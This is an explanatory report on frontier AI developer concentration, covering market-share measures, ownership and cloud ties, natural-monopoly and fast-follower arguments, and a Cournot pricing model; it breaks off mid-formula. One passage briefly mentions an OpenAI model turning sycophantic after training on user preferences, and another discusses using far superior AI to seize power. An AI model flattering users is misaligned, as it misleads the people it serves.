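# Justifications for limiting concentration among frontier AI developers

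## What does it mean to limit concentration among frontier AI developers?

A frontier developer is a company or public body that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Such models include those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Training one takes chips, data and specialist staff on a scale that few organisations can afford, and in late 2026 a handful of companies, most of them American, do most of this training. Concentration is the degree to which a few organisations account for an activity, such as sales, usage, computing power or the best models. Governments have several ways to limit concentration, whether by keeping the number of frontier developers from falling or by keeping one company from pulling far ahead of the others. Writers on competition, democracy, infrastructure and AI safety have given different reasons for doing so, and these reasons call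 for different limits.

### Who the frontier developers are

Published lists of frontier AI developers agree on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but differ on the rest. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, a commentary on California's law for frontier models, names these three as examples of firms the law covers. In the Los Angeles Times' *The Jensen Huang affair is a warning against market concentration* (2026), law professor Nikolas Guggenberger writes that five people effectively control frontier development: the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, lists Microsoft among the top laboratories. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) also includes Amazon.

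Chinese developers make the count even harder. Moonshot, for instance, offers Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model, which means it publishes the trained parameters for others to run and adapt. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. The count changes by several companies depending on whether one considers four months behind to be "near" the frontier.

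A statute needs a more precise definition. California's Senate Bill 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or begun to, is a frontier developer. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill's drafters raised this figure from $100 million to address opponents' concerns. Because the computing threshold is fixed while the frontier advances, a company may cross it and still be far behind the leaders. The law therefore requires a state department to recommend each year whether to update the definitions. The relative definition is more useful for questions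 of concentration, which depend on how developers compare with each other.

### How to measure concentration

Economists and competition authorities usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* calculates it by squaring each firm's percentage market share and adding up the squares.

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

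The result lies near 0 for a market of very many small firms and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. Four equal firms give 4 × 25² = 2,500. One can also write the shares as fractions of one, a less common form that ProMarket (2024) describes. The same market then has an index of 0.25, and the reciprocal, 1/0.25 = 4, is the number of equal-sized firms that would produce that index. (On the ordinary scale the reciprocal is 10,000 divided by the HHI.)

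With equal firms the reciprocal only returns the number one started from. It becomes informative when firms are unequal. Suppose one developer has 70% of sales and three others have 10% each. The HHI is 5,200 and the reciprocal about 1.9, so this market of four companies is slightly more concentrated than one that two equal firms share. A little algebra separates the two causes:

HHI = 10,000/n + n × V

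Here n is the number of firms and V is the variance of their shares. In the example, 2,500 points come from there being only four firms and the other 2,700 from their unequal sizes.

The index's usefulness depends on what its shares measure. In August 2026, open models processed more than half of the text on Vercel, a platform that routes software developers' requests to AI models, while Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending, TechCentral.ie reported. Vercel's customers seem to rely mainly on open models when shares are measured by volume, but mainly on one closed supplier when they are measured by spending.

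### Four aims that people often run together

"Limiting concentration" can mean capping any one firm's share, keeping a minimum number of firms, keeping firms independent of each other, or limiting how far one firm may lead the others. A policy can achieve any one of these without achieving the other three.

A cap on market share limits the largest developer. It also implies a weak minimum on the number of developers. If no firm may exceed 40% of sales, at least three firms must exist, but the cap does not restrict who owns them.

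Keeping a minimum number of firms guards against losing competitors to mergers and failures. But a market with shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent would meet a minimum of four firms even if the three small ones offered customers no serious alternative. The number of firms matters less when a market is contestable, meaning that new or smaller firms can easily enter it and take customers from the leaders. Two incumbents may then behave almost as if they had many rivals.

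Keeping the number of frontier developers up may also be expensive. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) argues that machine learning has some characteristics of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply at lower total cost than two or more firms could. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) is more guarded. It describes competition among leading developers as fierce, but finds economies of scale and scope that may push the market towards concentration later.

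Independence depends on who can influence a developer's decisions, which is harder to establish than the number of firms. Anthropic is the best-documented case, because it had to publish a prospectus before selling shares to the public. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its strategic business partners mainly hold non-voting shares, a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust whose trustees have no financial interest elects a majority of the board. Formally, no rival controls Anthropic. But Amazon was to own 14.7% of it after the listing and Google 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*.

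Supply and sales tie the companies together more tightly than the shares do. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that customers who bought through those three companies' clouds brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic has also committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon, and up to $120.5 billion on computing power from SpaceXAI, whose parent sells the rival Grok models. The prospectus warns investors that the cloud companies can see Anthropic's commercial terms and could favour their own models. The extreme form of this is using control over an input or a sales channel to shut rivals out, which competition lawyers call foreclosure.

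Frontier developers are also linked by common investors. Guggenberger notes in the Los Angeles Times that Nvidia, which designs most of the chips in question, put $30 billion into OpenAI and planned to put $10 billion into Anthropic after the listing. An HHI based on sales would not reflect any of these ties.

A capability lead is the time or performance gap between the best developer and the next. TechCentral.ie judged that, by late 2026, no paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google had stayed on top for long. But released models may understate the gap. Ya Libnan reported that on 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new attack on the mathematics of recent encryption standards, though the attack requires impractical amounts of computing power. Because unreleased models have no sales or users, a developer could be far ahead in capability with only a modest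 market share.

Limiting one developer's lead is different from limiting the speed of development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build the next one. If every developer keeps to the same pause, the leader may stay as far ahead as before.

### The instruments

Merger control is the legal review of mergers and acquisitions, with power to block them or attach conditions. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, a large enough rise in the HHI creates a presumption of harm. Merger control can keep two firms from combining, but it does not restrict a firm that grows by winning customers. A break-up divides a company into separately owned ones. Separation of business lines bars a company from operating in two linked markets, such as cloud computing and AI models. Ownership caps limit the stake a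 company may hold in another. Access and interoperability duties oblige a company to supply rivals on fair terms or to make its products work with theirs. Public development means the state trains models itself or provides the computing power for others to do so. Senate Bill 53, for example, sets up a consortium to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Licence conditions attach terms, such as audits or a waiting period, to permission to train or release a model.

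Some of these have already been used in older industries. In 1956 a settlement with the American government obliged the telephone monopoly AT&T to license its patents free of charge and kept it out of every industry but telecommunications. The settlement combined an access duty with a separation of business lines, but left the telephone monopoly in place. Corrigan cites economists who found that follow-on innovation outside telecommunications then rose by 15%. So an instrument can open neighbouring markets without adding competitors in the original one.

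How much a limit restrains a company depends on its details. For example, Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic are capped by contract, but each investor can waive its own cap, which it could not do if the cap were set by law. Amazon chose not to waive its cap. According to Asianet Newsable, Amazon would have held 23.8% of Anthropic if it had waived the cap and converted all its loan notes into shares.

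A newer target for interoperability duties is personal AI agents, programs that buy things, send messages and make bookings for their users. Von Thun (2026), in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, argues that an agent with years of knowledge about its user, and connections to the user's bank and calendar, will be much harder to leave than a chatbot. If he is right, several developers could survive with few customers ever switching between them, and requiring developers to let users take their data and connections elsewhere would help competition more than adding another supplier.

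Licensing can work against other efforts to limit concentration. Amodei has suggested that the government should have authority to block training or releases. David Sacks, who co-chairs the American president's council on science and technology, called the plan regulatory capture and said it imposes fixed costs "that big labs can absorb". *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports similar criticism that a slowdown could consolidate the power of the leading laboratories just as others try to catch up. A size threshold like California's partly meets this objection because it spares small developers, but it does not help a challenger that has just grown large enough to fall under the rules.

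### Five grounds and the harms behind them

The economic argument for a limit is that buyers with few suppliers pay higher prices and see less innovation. The argument from political plurality is that public debate narrows when a few companies' models supply much of what people read and the answers to what they ask. A limit may also help protect against someone using control of far superior AI to take over a state. The resilience argument is that when many users and institutions depend on the same supplier, its failure disrupts them all at once. The safety argument is that competition among developers affects how carefully they build and test their models.

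These harms arise in different ways, which affects whether the number of firms, their independence or the leader's advantage matters. For the economic justification, the number of firms and contestability (how easily new firms can enter) matter because customers who are overcharged need another supplier to turn to. A leader's technical advantage does little economic harm as long as the next-best model meets customers' needs. Independence matters to the extent that the firms' owners and suppliers could weaken competition or shut rivals out.

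Plurality is the presence of several independently controlled sources of information or influence, and it does not depend on price competition. Two chatbots with the same owner count as one source, even if both are cheap and excellent. A merger could therefore reduce plurality without changing prices.

Resilience is the ability of users and institutions to keep working when a supplier or a model fails or is withdrawn, and it requires a different kind of independence. The main threat to it is common-cause failure, where one fault makes several apparently separate systems fail together. Developers with different owners give little protection if they rent the same data centres. Guggenberger recalls in the Los Angeles Times that a 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud business cut millions of people off from critical applications. Similar methods can also make systems fail together. Corrigan warns of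 a "digital monoculture", in which a few developers make nearly identical models with the same weak points. One owner running two unrelated systems might provide more resilience than two owners running near-copies, though it would do nothing for plurality.

When the concern is seizures of power, the leading developer's lead in capabilities becomes especially important. Other developers can check the leader only if their models are good enough to detect or resist what the leader's models can do. A rival two years behind may be no check at all, however many customers it has. Korinek and Vipra expect market concentration to matter more as AI grows more capable, because it could turn into an unprecedented accumulation of power.

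The safety justification also depends on how far ahead the leading developer is, but it may call for the opposite policy. Racing means developing faster, and with less safety work, than developers would jointly choose, because each fears losing to a rival. If close rivals race hardest, a comfortable lead gives the leader time for tests it would otherwise skip, and fewer developers may be safer than many. A government that narrows the lead to guard against a seizure of power may therefore take away time the leader could have used to test its next model. Developers could also agree to slow down together, but they might need an antitrust exemption, which lets competitors make agreements that competition law might otherwise forbid.

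## How concentrated is frontier AI development, and is it becoming more so?

Estimates of concentration among frontier developers differ about tenfold, depending on what one counts. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) for each stage of the AI supply chain, from minerals to finished models, and found that developers were the least concentrated stage. American competition agencies treat a market as highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800. The last column below converts some of these values into the number of equal-sized firms that would produce them.

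| What the shares measure | HHI | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|
| New frontier models in 2025, by developer | about 490 | 20 |
| Use of frontier models on OpenRouter, July 2026 | about 1,150 | 9 |
| Cloud infrastructure, 2025 | 1,410 | 7 |
| High-bandwidth memory, 2025 | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging, 2025 | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 10,000 | 1 |

TSMC does about 90% of advanced packaging, the step that joins logic and memory chips into a working AI processor. Only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Competing frontier developers all depend on these two suppliers.

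The figure for model usage comes from one website, OpenRouter, which passes software developers' requests on to whichever model they choose. Akimitsu took each provider's share of OpenRouter's activity on 20 July 2026. The largest provider had 19% and no other reached 16%. Akimitsu calls the figure a proxy and warns that it is a snapshot of a single platform. OpenRouter's users have picked a service that makes switching easy, so they probably switch more often, and care more about price, than a company with a yearly contract. The data also excludes use of the ChatGPT app. OpenAI told investors that ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That implies almost 1.2 billion users a week.

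The value of 490 is even less informative about the market. It comes from Epoch AI's list of model releases, which includes 164 frontier models for 2025 alone, and it gives an obscure model the same weight as one with a billion users. It implies about twenty equal developers, and nobody who lists the frontier developers describes them that way.

### An estimate from revenue

Anthropic reported revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). An unnamed person told Bloomberg that OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the same quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). If these two companies were the whole market, Anthropic would have 63% of it and OpenAI 37%. The HHI would be about 5,300, the same as in a market of about 1.9 equal-sized firms.

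Of course they are not the whole market, and comparable figures are lacking for Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers. But one can still ask how large the others would have to be to change the result. Let R be their combined revenue from models in that quarter, in billions of dollars, and suppose they are all so small that their squared shares add almost nothing. Then:

HHI = 10,000 × (16.96² + 10²) / (26.96 + R)²

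With R at 10, the HHI is still about 2,800. It falls below 1,800 only when R exceeds about 19.4, which would mean the other developers together outsold Anthropic. If any of them is large, as Google may well be, the HHI is higher than the formula gives.

The two companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI includes only its own share of some of these sales, as the Russian-language report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) points out. Sales through cloud partners made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year. Subtracting 48% from its third-quarter revenue would overcorrect, but it gives a lower limit of about $8.8 billion, which would put Anthropic behind OpenAI. The HHI for the two firms would stay at about 5,000, although R would then need to exceed only 12.6 to bring the market's HHI below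 1,800. The published figures therefore leave some doubt about which company is larger, but they still make it unlikely that revenue is spread as widely as usage on OpenRouter.

Price explains much of the disagreement. Open-weight models are cheap, and customers use them for large volumes of undemanding work. Price probably also explains the gap between volume and spending on Vercel. Spending is the more useful measure for concerns about overcharging, and volume for concerns about whose models write most of what people read.

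### Is concentration rising?

Revenue data show a change of leader more clearly than a trend in concentration. At the end of 2023, according to market estimates that Korinek and Vipra reproduce, OpenAI had 39% of spending on generative AI, Microsoft 30% and Google 7%. Because Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, the two can be counted as a single supplier, which gives an HHI of at least 4,800. If they are counted separately, these three shares give only about 2,500.

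By the third quarter of 2025, OpenAI had roughly 70% of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. A year later, Anthropic had 63%. The 70% share is inferred from the two companies' growth over that year. OpenAI's revenue grew nearly threefold, while Anthropic's grew by about 1,127%, according to press reports collected in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). The HHI for the pair fell slightly, from about 5,900 to 5,300, even though Anthropic overtook OpenAI.

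Cheaper models have meanwhile taken a larger share of business use. Open-weight models accounted for more than a third of the text that companies processed with AI in September 2026, up from 23% a year earlier, according to a survey of 200 companies in Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026). Respondents expected the share to reach 41% within another year. Microsoft and Meta, two large customers of Anthropic, also cut their internal use of Claude in favour of their own models.

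Concentration has risen more clearly by country than by firm. Akimitsu puts the HHI for frontier developers' home countries at 2,977 in 2023 and 5,539 in 2026, while the index for individual developers stayed near 500. But the 2026 value is based on only 23 models. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones 68, which implies an index of about 4,000. On this measure, concentration by country has increased since 2023, but by less than the 2026 value suggests.

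### What market shares leave out

In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra recall, GPT-4 had a large technical lead over every other model. By November 2024, sixteen laboratories had produced something better than the original GPT-4. Korinek and Vipra compared the leaders with ratings from a website where people judge two models' answers to the same request. A difference of Δ points between models A and B corresponds to a probability:

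P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

OpenAI's best model was 37 points ahead of Google's, so people would prefer its answer about 55% of the time. They would prefer it to the answer from Anthropic's fourth-place model about 58% of the time. The models were close substitutes for ordinary requests, although such ratings may be a poor measure of performance on the hardest tasks, where a small advantage could be very valuable.

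The leader has also changed often. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib name four companies that could plausibly have claimed the world's best model at some point in the previous two to three years: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. xAI, now SpaceXAI, reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which shows that new companies can enter the market, at least if they have Elon Musk's access to money.

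Goldstein and Salib put open-weight models about six months behind the frontier, while Epoch AI's average is four months. Either lag is short compared with the years a firm can stay dominant in other industries. But these estimates cover only models that the public can use, and a developer may keep its best model for its own work. Financial Express reports that Anthropic attributes more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026 to Claude. If such work speeds up development of the next model, market shares leave out some of the most valuable uses of frontier AI.

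Some AI developers also share investors. Korinek and Vipra list Microsoft and Nvidia as investors in OpenAI, Inflection and Mistral. In October 2024, OpenAI insisted that its new investors, including Nvidia, not invest in its rivals. Nvidia later planned to invest in Anthropic, so the restriction evidently did not last.

Goldstein and Salib give these stakes little weight because none of the large investors owns or controls the start-ups outright, and because Microsoft and OpenAI quarrel as often as they cooperate. Anthropic's share structure partly supports their view, since its business partners mainly hold non-voting shares. But those shares generally become voting shares when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A partner without votes can therefore still affect who votes later.

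Market shares may also not reflect the loss of a potential competitor. In 2024 Microsoft paid $650 million to license the technology of Inflection, a start-up that built its own large models, and hired most of its staff. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI, and Amazon with Adept. Mint's *Meta’s Manus purchase fits a pattern of global AI industry consolidation* (2026) describes such arrangements as a way to avoid antitrust review. The start-ups had small sales, so losing them as competitors barely changes an HHI, but each might have reached the frontier by itself.

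### The natural monopoly argument

Several developers may compete today and still be unable to survive together. The argument that AI is a natural monopoly begins with costs. Suppose that training a model costs F and each answer costs c. A firm that supplies Q answers then has total costs of:

C(Q) = F + cQ

If two firms divide the same output, so that Q = Q₁ + Q₂, each has to train a model:

C(Q₁) + C(Q₂) = 2F + cQ

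One firm can supply the whole market for F less than two firms can, because the fixed cost F is incurred only once. Economists call a cost function subadditive when C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂) for every way of dividing output Q between two firms, and this is the formal condition for a natural monopoly. The average cost of an answer is F/Q + c, where c is the cost of each additional answer. This average also falls as output grows, so a firm with more customers can charge less than its rival and still cover its costs.

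Korinek and Vipra find this pattern in the industry's figures. Epoch AI estimated the computing cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra at $130 million in 2023, while OpenAI charged $1 for about 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) from GPT-4o, which was probably close to the cost of producing them. A developer can also spread the fixed cost F over many industries, because the same model can do copy-editing, programming and health advice. F is growing, as spending on computing power for frontier systems rose by a factor of about 3.1 a year over fifteen years. At that rate, it would grow about 280-fold in five years.

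Narechania and Sitaraman add that a popular model attracts more users, whose conversations supply more training data, which improves the model and attracts still more users. This feedback loop works through quality rather than costs, and it could make the market tip, meaning that a small early lead grows until nearly everyone uses one supplier. Talent may reinforce the effect. Korinek and Vipra observe that researchers prefer employers with enough computing power for cutting-edge work, so the best-equipped laboratory can also hire the best people.

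Fierce price competition is consistent with a trend toward concentration. Two firms that have already built similar models can keep undercutting each other until the price only covers the cost of running them. Neither then recovers its fixed costs, and eventually one leaves the market. Korinek and Vipra described something close to this in 2024, when many observers thought prices barely covered running costs. PYMNTS reports that two years later OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on quarterly revenue of $10 billion, while Anthropic lost $567 million. Losses like OpenAI's could come from investment in a growing market or from a contest that not every firm will survive, and the accounts alone are not enough to tell which.

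RAND's *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (2024), by Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk, examines this question. Goldstein and Salib list it among the studies that warn of monopoly, and treat Narechania and Sitaraman's analysis as broadly representative of those studies. They object that the studies predate both the shift to reasoning models and the success of cheap open models from China. The objection applies to RAND's study, but one of the works they list is from October 2025.

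### Fast followers and falling costs

Goldstein and Salib accept that training is expensive and answers are cheap, but they argue that the fixed cost of training, F, matters only in relation to the size of the market. Their figures for OpenAI are $1 billion to train GPT-5 (which they call speculation), perhaps $5 billion to run ChatGPT, and more than $13 billion in expected revenue for 2025. On these numbers, a second firm that trained its own model would add only $1 billion, or a sixth, to the total cost of $6 billion.

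This shows that duplication is affordable, which is a weaker claim than the paper's title makes. The cost function is still subadditive, because a single firm would avoid paying the fixed cost F twice. To show how a market with high fixed costs can avoid monopoly, the paper uses the example of a ping-pong ball factory. Once the factory is at capacity, a second firm may be able to build the next one more cheaply than the first firm could. A model has no comparable limit, since its owner can copy it onto more chips without training it again. The paper's better argument is that products differ. If some customers want Claude and others ChatGPT, a single firm would have to train two models to satisfy everyone, and much of the saving would disappear.

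Their estimate of F may also be too low for late 2026. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Financial Express. That sum covers running models as well as training them, and the payments extend over years, so it is not an estimate of F. But it is about thirteen times Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate, and few newcomers could commit that much.

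Goldstein and Salib's main argument concerns fast followers, companies that match the frontier a few months late at much lower cost. They cite Epoch AI's estimate that training costs halve every eight months. After t months, the cost of matching a given model would be:

F × 2^(−t/8)

A follower who waits six months thus saves about 40%, and one who waits twenty months saves about 82%. Goldstein and Salib give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose V3 model came out in late 2024, about twenty months after GPT-4, and outperformed it. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. By the formula, V3 should have cost about $18 million, but DeepSeek reported just over $5 million. DeepSeek's figure excludes the research that made such cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure also excludes research, and that anyone can now repeat what DeepSeek published.

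Falling costs alone therefore do not make it very cheap to follow the leader six months later. The argument also relies on the claim that capability rises slowly with computing power, following a power law in which doubling performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing power. If this means a thousandfold increase, a model with 90% of the leader's performance needs only about 35% of the computing power. Combined with a six-month delay, this reduces the follower's cost to about a fifth of the leader's.

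A model with 90% of the best model's performance may be worth more or less than 90% of its price, depending on the task. It may be worth just as much as the best model for summarising a document, but for a long programming task, where one mistake can ruin the result, customers may pay several times more for the better model. Anthropic's revenue suggests that many do. Goldstein and Salib concede that a leader can charge monopoly prices for whatever no open model can yet do. Followers limit how long that advantage lasts, but the leader can renew it with each new model as long as it can pay for the next round of training.

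They have a stronger reply to the argument that user data helps leading developers stay ahead. Developers now improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning. Engineers build virtual environments with problems that have checkable answers, let the model make many attempts, and adjust it so that successful reasoning becomes more likely. Customer conversations contribute little to this process. Too much training on users' preferences can also make a model worse, as OpenAI found when one of its models became sycophantic. A large user base therefore no longer leads automatically to a better model.

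But a developer also has to pay for the environments before it sells any answers, and it needs skilled engineers and a great deal of computing power to use them. Reinforcement learning therefore adds to F, even as it weakens the case that user data will tip the market. User data might regain importance, however. Goldstein and Salib imagine a model that learns an electrician's work by directing a person through a video link. Newcomers also still need ordinary text at the start of training. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79% of American news sites block OpenAI's crawlers, so newcomers may have to pay for material that the incumbents collected free.

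On balance, Goldstein and Salib give good reasons to doubt that a single developer will soon supply the whole market, but they do not show that the frontier can support four or five. Their argument and the 2026 revenue figures are both consistent with a market of two or three frontier companies and many cheaper followers.

### What could change the answer

The argument about followers depends on them staying a roughly constant distance behind. Automated AI research could make that distance matter more. Suppose an open-weight developer always stays four months behind. If AI systems double the speed of research across the industry, those four months will contain as much progress as eight did before, so the developer will be further behind in capability.

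The lag could grow if the leader keeps its best research systems to itself. Followers would then have weaker tools and could not copy the leader's unpublished methods, whereas they can copy DeepSeek's published ones. Each new model would help the leader build the next one sooner, so its lead would compound. Anthropic's claim that Claude writes 90% of its code does not prove that this has begun, because writing code is only one part of research and competitors can buy access to most of the leaders' models. Open-weight models have also gained customers as this automation has spread, which is evidence against a rapidly compounding lead so far.

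A shortage of computing power would also hurt followers. Developers that reserved chips and electricity early can keep working, while a follower may find no capacity that it can afford, even with a cheaper training method. Even a free model needs chips to run on, and one company supplies about 86% of AI processors, according to Akimitsu. A new power plant in the United States typically waits about five years for a connection to the grid. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the American telecommunications regulator, warned that three companies control two-thirds of AI computing power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025).

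Wheeler (2026) has since warned, in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, that a financial crash could have a similar effect, with dominant firms absorbing their rivals after a railroad-style bust unless regulators act first. *Off the Rails* (2026), from the investment newsletter Fat Tail Daily, recounts that American railroad companies in the nineteenth century built far ahead of demand, largely with borrowed money, and that most lines failed after the Panic of 1873. Investment in AI may be even larger relative to the economy. An economist's estimate in Prospect's *AI’s railroad to corruption* puts American spending on AI data centres at 3.63% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, compared with 2.24% for railroads between 1870 and 1890.

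Some conditions for a bust were in place by late 2026. Chip stocks had fallen about 40% from their June peak and Anthropic's shares were trading below their offer price, according to Fat Tail Daily. OpenAI's annualized revenue stayed at about $50 billion from September to November, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). None of this amounts to a crash, and OpenAI could still raise money.

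A crash would hurt some developers more than others. OpenAI depends on investors to cover its losses, whereas Google can pay for its models out of other businesses. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that the large technology companies can bear short-term losses that would ruin others. Amazon, Microsoft and Google would also be obvious buyers for a failing developer, since they already supply the leading developers and own shares in them. Bloomberg Opinion notes that the cloud companies would suffer too, because they have invested billions in AI firms and data centres. They might therefore have less money for acquisitions than Wheeler's warning implies.

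A bust could help new entrants. Chips and experienced staff would become cheaper, and published models would remain available after their developers failed. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* suggests that research on open-weight models could serve as the abandoned asset that later innovators build on, provided that regulation supports it. Much would depend on who ended up with the data centres. If the surviving cloud companies bought them all, new entrants would have free models but only a few companies from which to rent the computing power to run them.

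### Acting early or waiting

Narechania and Sitaraman want governments to act now, including by regulating AI companies' rates and financing competitors. They fear that if governments wait, harm will accumulate and a company that has become a monopolist will be better able to resist regulation. Goldstein and Salib recommend doing nothing for now, partly because they think some market power encourages innovation. They especially oppose treating a developer as a public utility, with the state overseeing its prices and quality, because even experts disagree about how the technology will develop.

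Either course could be hard to reverse. According to a textbook that Goldstein and Salib quote, regulation often outlives the natural monopoly that justified it. American railroads, for instance, lost much of their cost advantage when trucks arrived in the 1920s. A merger is also hard to undo once two companies have combined their staff, models and computing contracts.

Given the evidence up to late 2026, utility regulation looks premature, because the lead has changed hands often and cheap alternatives are close behind. Waiting to review acquisitions, including deals that license a start-up's technology and hire its staff, would be just as hard to justify. Such reviews do little harm if the market stays competitive, and a government that waits for a crash may have to choose between letting a failing developer be bought and letting it close. Governments could also require developers to report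 their revenue on a common basis, their computing capacity, and the abilities of models they use only internally. Governments would then notice if open-weight models began to fall further behind, or if one company stayed ahead through several generations of models. Either development would strengthen the case for stronger measures.

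## What economic harm does concentration do?

Customers with only two or three suppliers usually pay more. A supplier without close rivals can also let quality slip, offer fewer kinds of product, or delay an invention that would compete with what it already sells. It can shut out firms that build on its models, such as makers of coding tools. Because many industries may come to rely on AI, the harm could spread well beyond the companies that buy it directly. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, notes that forecasts of productivity growth from AI assume broad access to powerful and affordable tools. Such access depends largely on whether new firms can enter the market and whether users can switch easily.

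Frontier developers do not seem to be overcharging yet. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was larger than its revenue. The economic argument for limiting concentration therefore depends mostly on what would happen to prices and products if there were fewer developers, or if the current ones stopped spending so much to win customers.

### How the number of firms affects prices

A standard way to think about this comes from the French mathematician Augustin Cournot. Each firm decides how much to supply, taking its rivals' output as given, and the price settles where customers buy the total. Suppose customers will buy Q units of AI work at a price of P = 100 − Q, and each unit costs 20 to produce. A firm that supplies q units while its rivals together supply r earns q × (80 − q − r), before fixed costs. Its best choice is q = (80 − r)/2. If n identical firms all choose this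 way, each supplies 80/(n + 1) units, and the price is:

P = 20 + 80/(n + 1)

Each firm now also pays a fixed cost of 100 to train a model. In the table, customers' surplus is what customers were willing to pay minus what they paid. Total surplus is customers' surplus plus the firms' profits.

| Firms | Price | Profit per firm | Customers' surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1,500 | 800 | 2,300 |
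| 2 | 46.7 | 611 | 1,422 | 2,644 |
| 3 | 40 | 300 | 1,800 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 36 | 156 | 2,048 | 2,672 |
| 5 | 33.3 | 78 | 2,222 | 2,611 |
| 7 | 30 | 0 | 2,450 | 2,450 |

The second firm lowers the price by 13.3 and the third by 6.7, but the sixth and seventh together lower it by only 3.3. Total surplus is highest with three firms, yet firms would keep entering until there were seven, the most that can cover their costs.

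Too many firms enter because a new firm takes most of its customers from existing firms, which economists call business stealing. The fourth firm sells 16 units, but total output rises by only 4, from 60 to 64. Those 4 extra units are worth 72 more to society than they cost to produce, but the firm spends 100 on training. Society therefore loses 28, while the firm makes a profit of 156.

The best number of firms depends on how large the fixed cost is relative to the market. If training cost 400 instead of 100, free entry would bring three firms, and total surplus would be highest with two. If training costs and demand grew at the same rate, the best number would stay the same. So the example does not show that the world needs three frontier developers.

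The harm also depends on whose gains one counts. If two of the three firms merged and saved one training cost, total surplus would fall by only 56, but customers would lose 378, and the firms would gain most of that. A government that cares mainly about customers therefore has a much stronger reason to object to the merger than one that adds up everyone's gains.

The result changes if firms sell identical products and compete by setting prices. Two firms then undercut each other until the price falls to 20, and such a price war can drive one of them out. Total surplus with two firms would be 3,000, higher than any total in the table, but neither firm would recover its training cost. A second firm that expects this will not enter, so the first can charge 60.

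Frontier AI has some features of both cases. Developers reserve chips and electricity years ahead, which limits how much they can sell and makes Cournot's assumption more reasonable. For routine work, though, price competition is probably the better description. If a fourth developer's model does well at some jobs that the other three do badly, it adds variety as well as taking business from them, so the example understates its value.

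### Expensive AI and displaced workers

The Cournot example leaves out what happens to workers AI replaces. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a country that buys AI from a foreign monopolist. In one sector of its economy, many firms sell differentiated products and can use AI in place of unskilled workers. The displaced workers move to a second sector, which does not use AI. As that sector takes in more workers, each additional one produces less, so unskilled wages fall.

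Workers displaced by AI can lose out even if AI is cheap. In the model, a slightly higher fee for AI does not lead firms to rehire them, because each firm either adopts AI or doesn't, and the increase is too small to reverse that decision. The displaced workers then pay more for what they buy without getting their old jobs back, which Athey and Scott Morton call "double harm".

The monopolist charges a usage fee for each unit of output and an access fee for each firm. The usage fee raises the cost of production. The access fee reduces the number of firms that can survive:

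N = αY / (σ × (F + φ))

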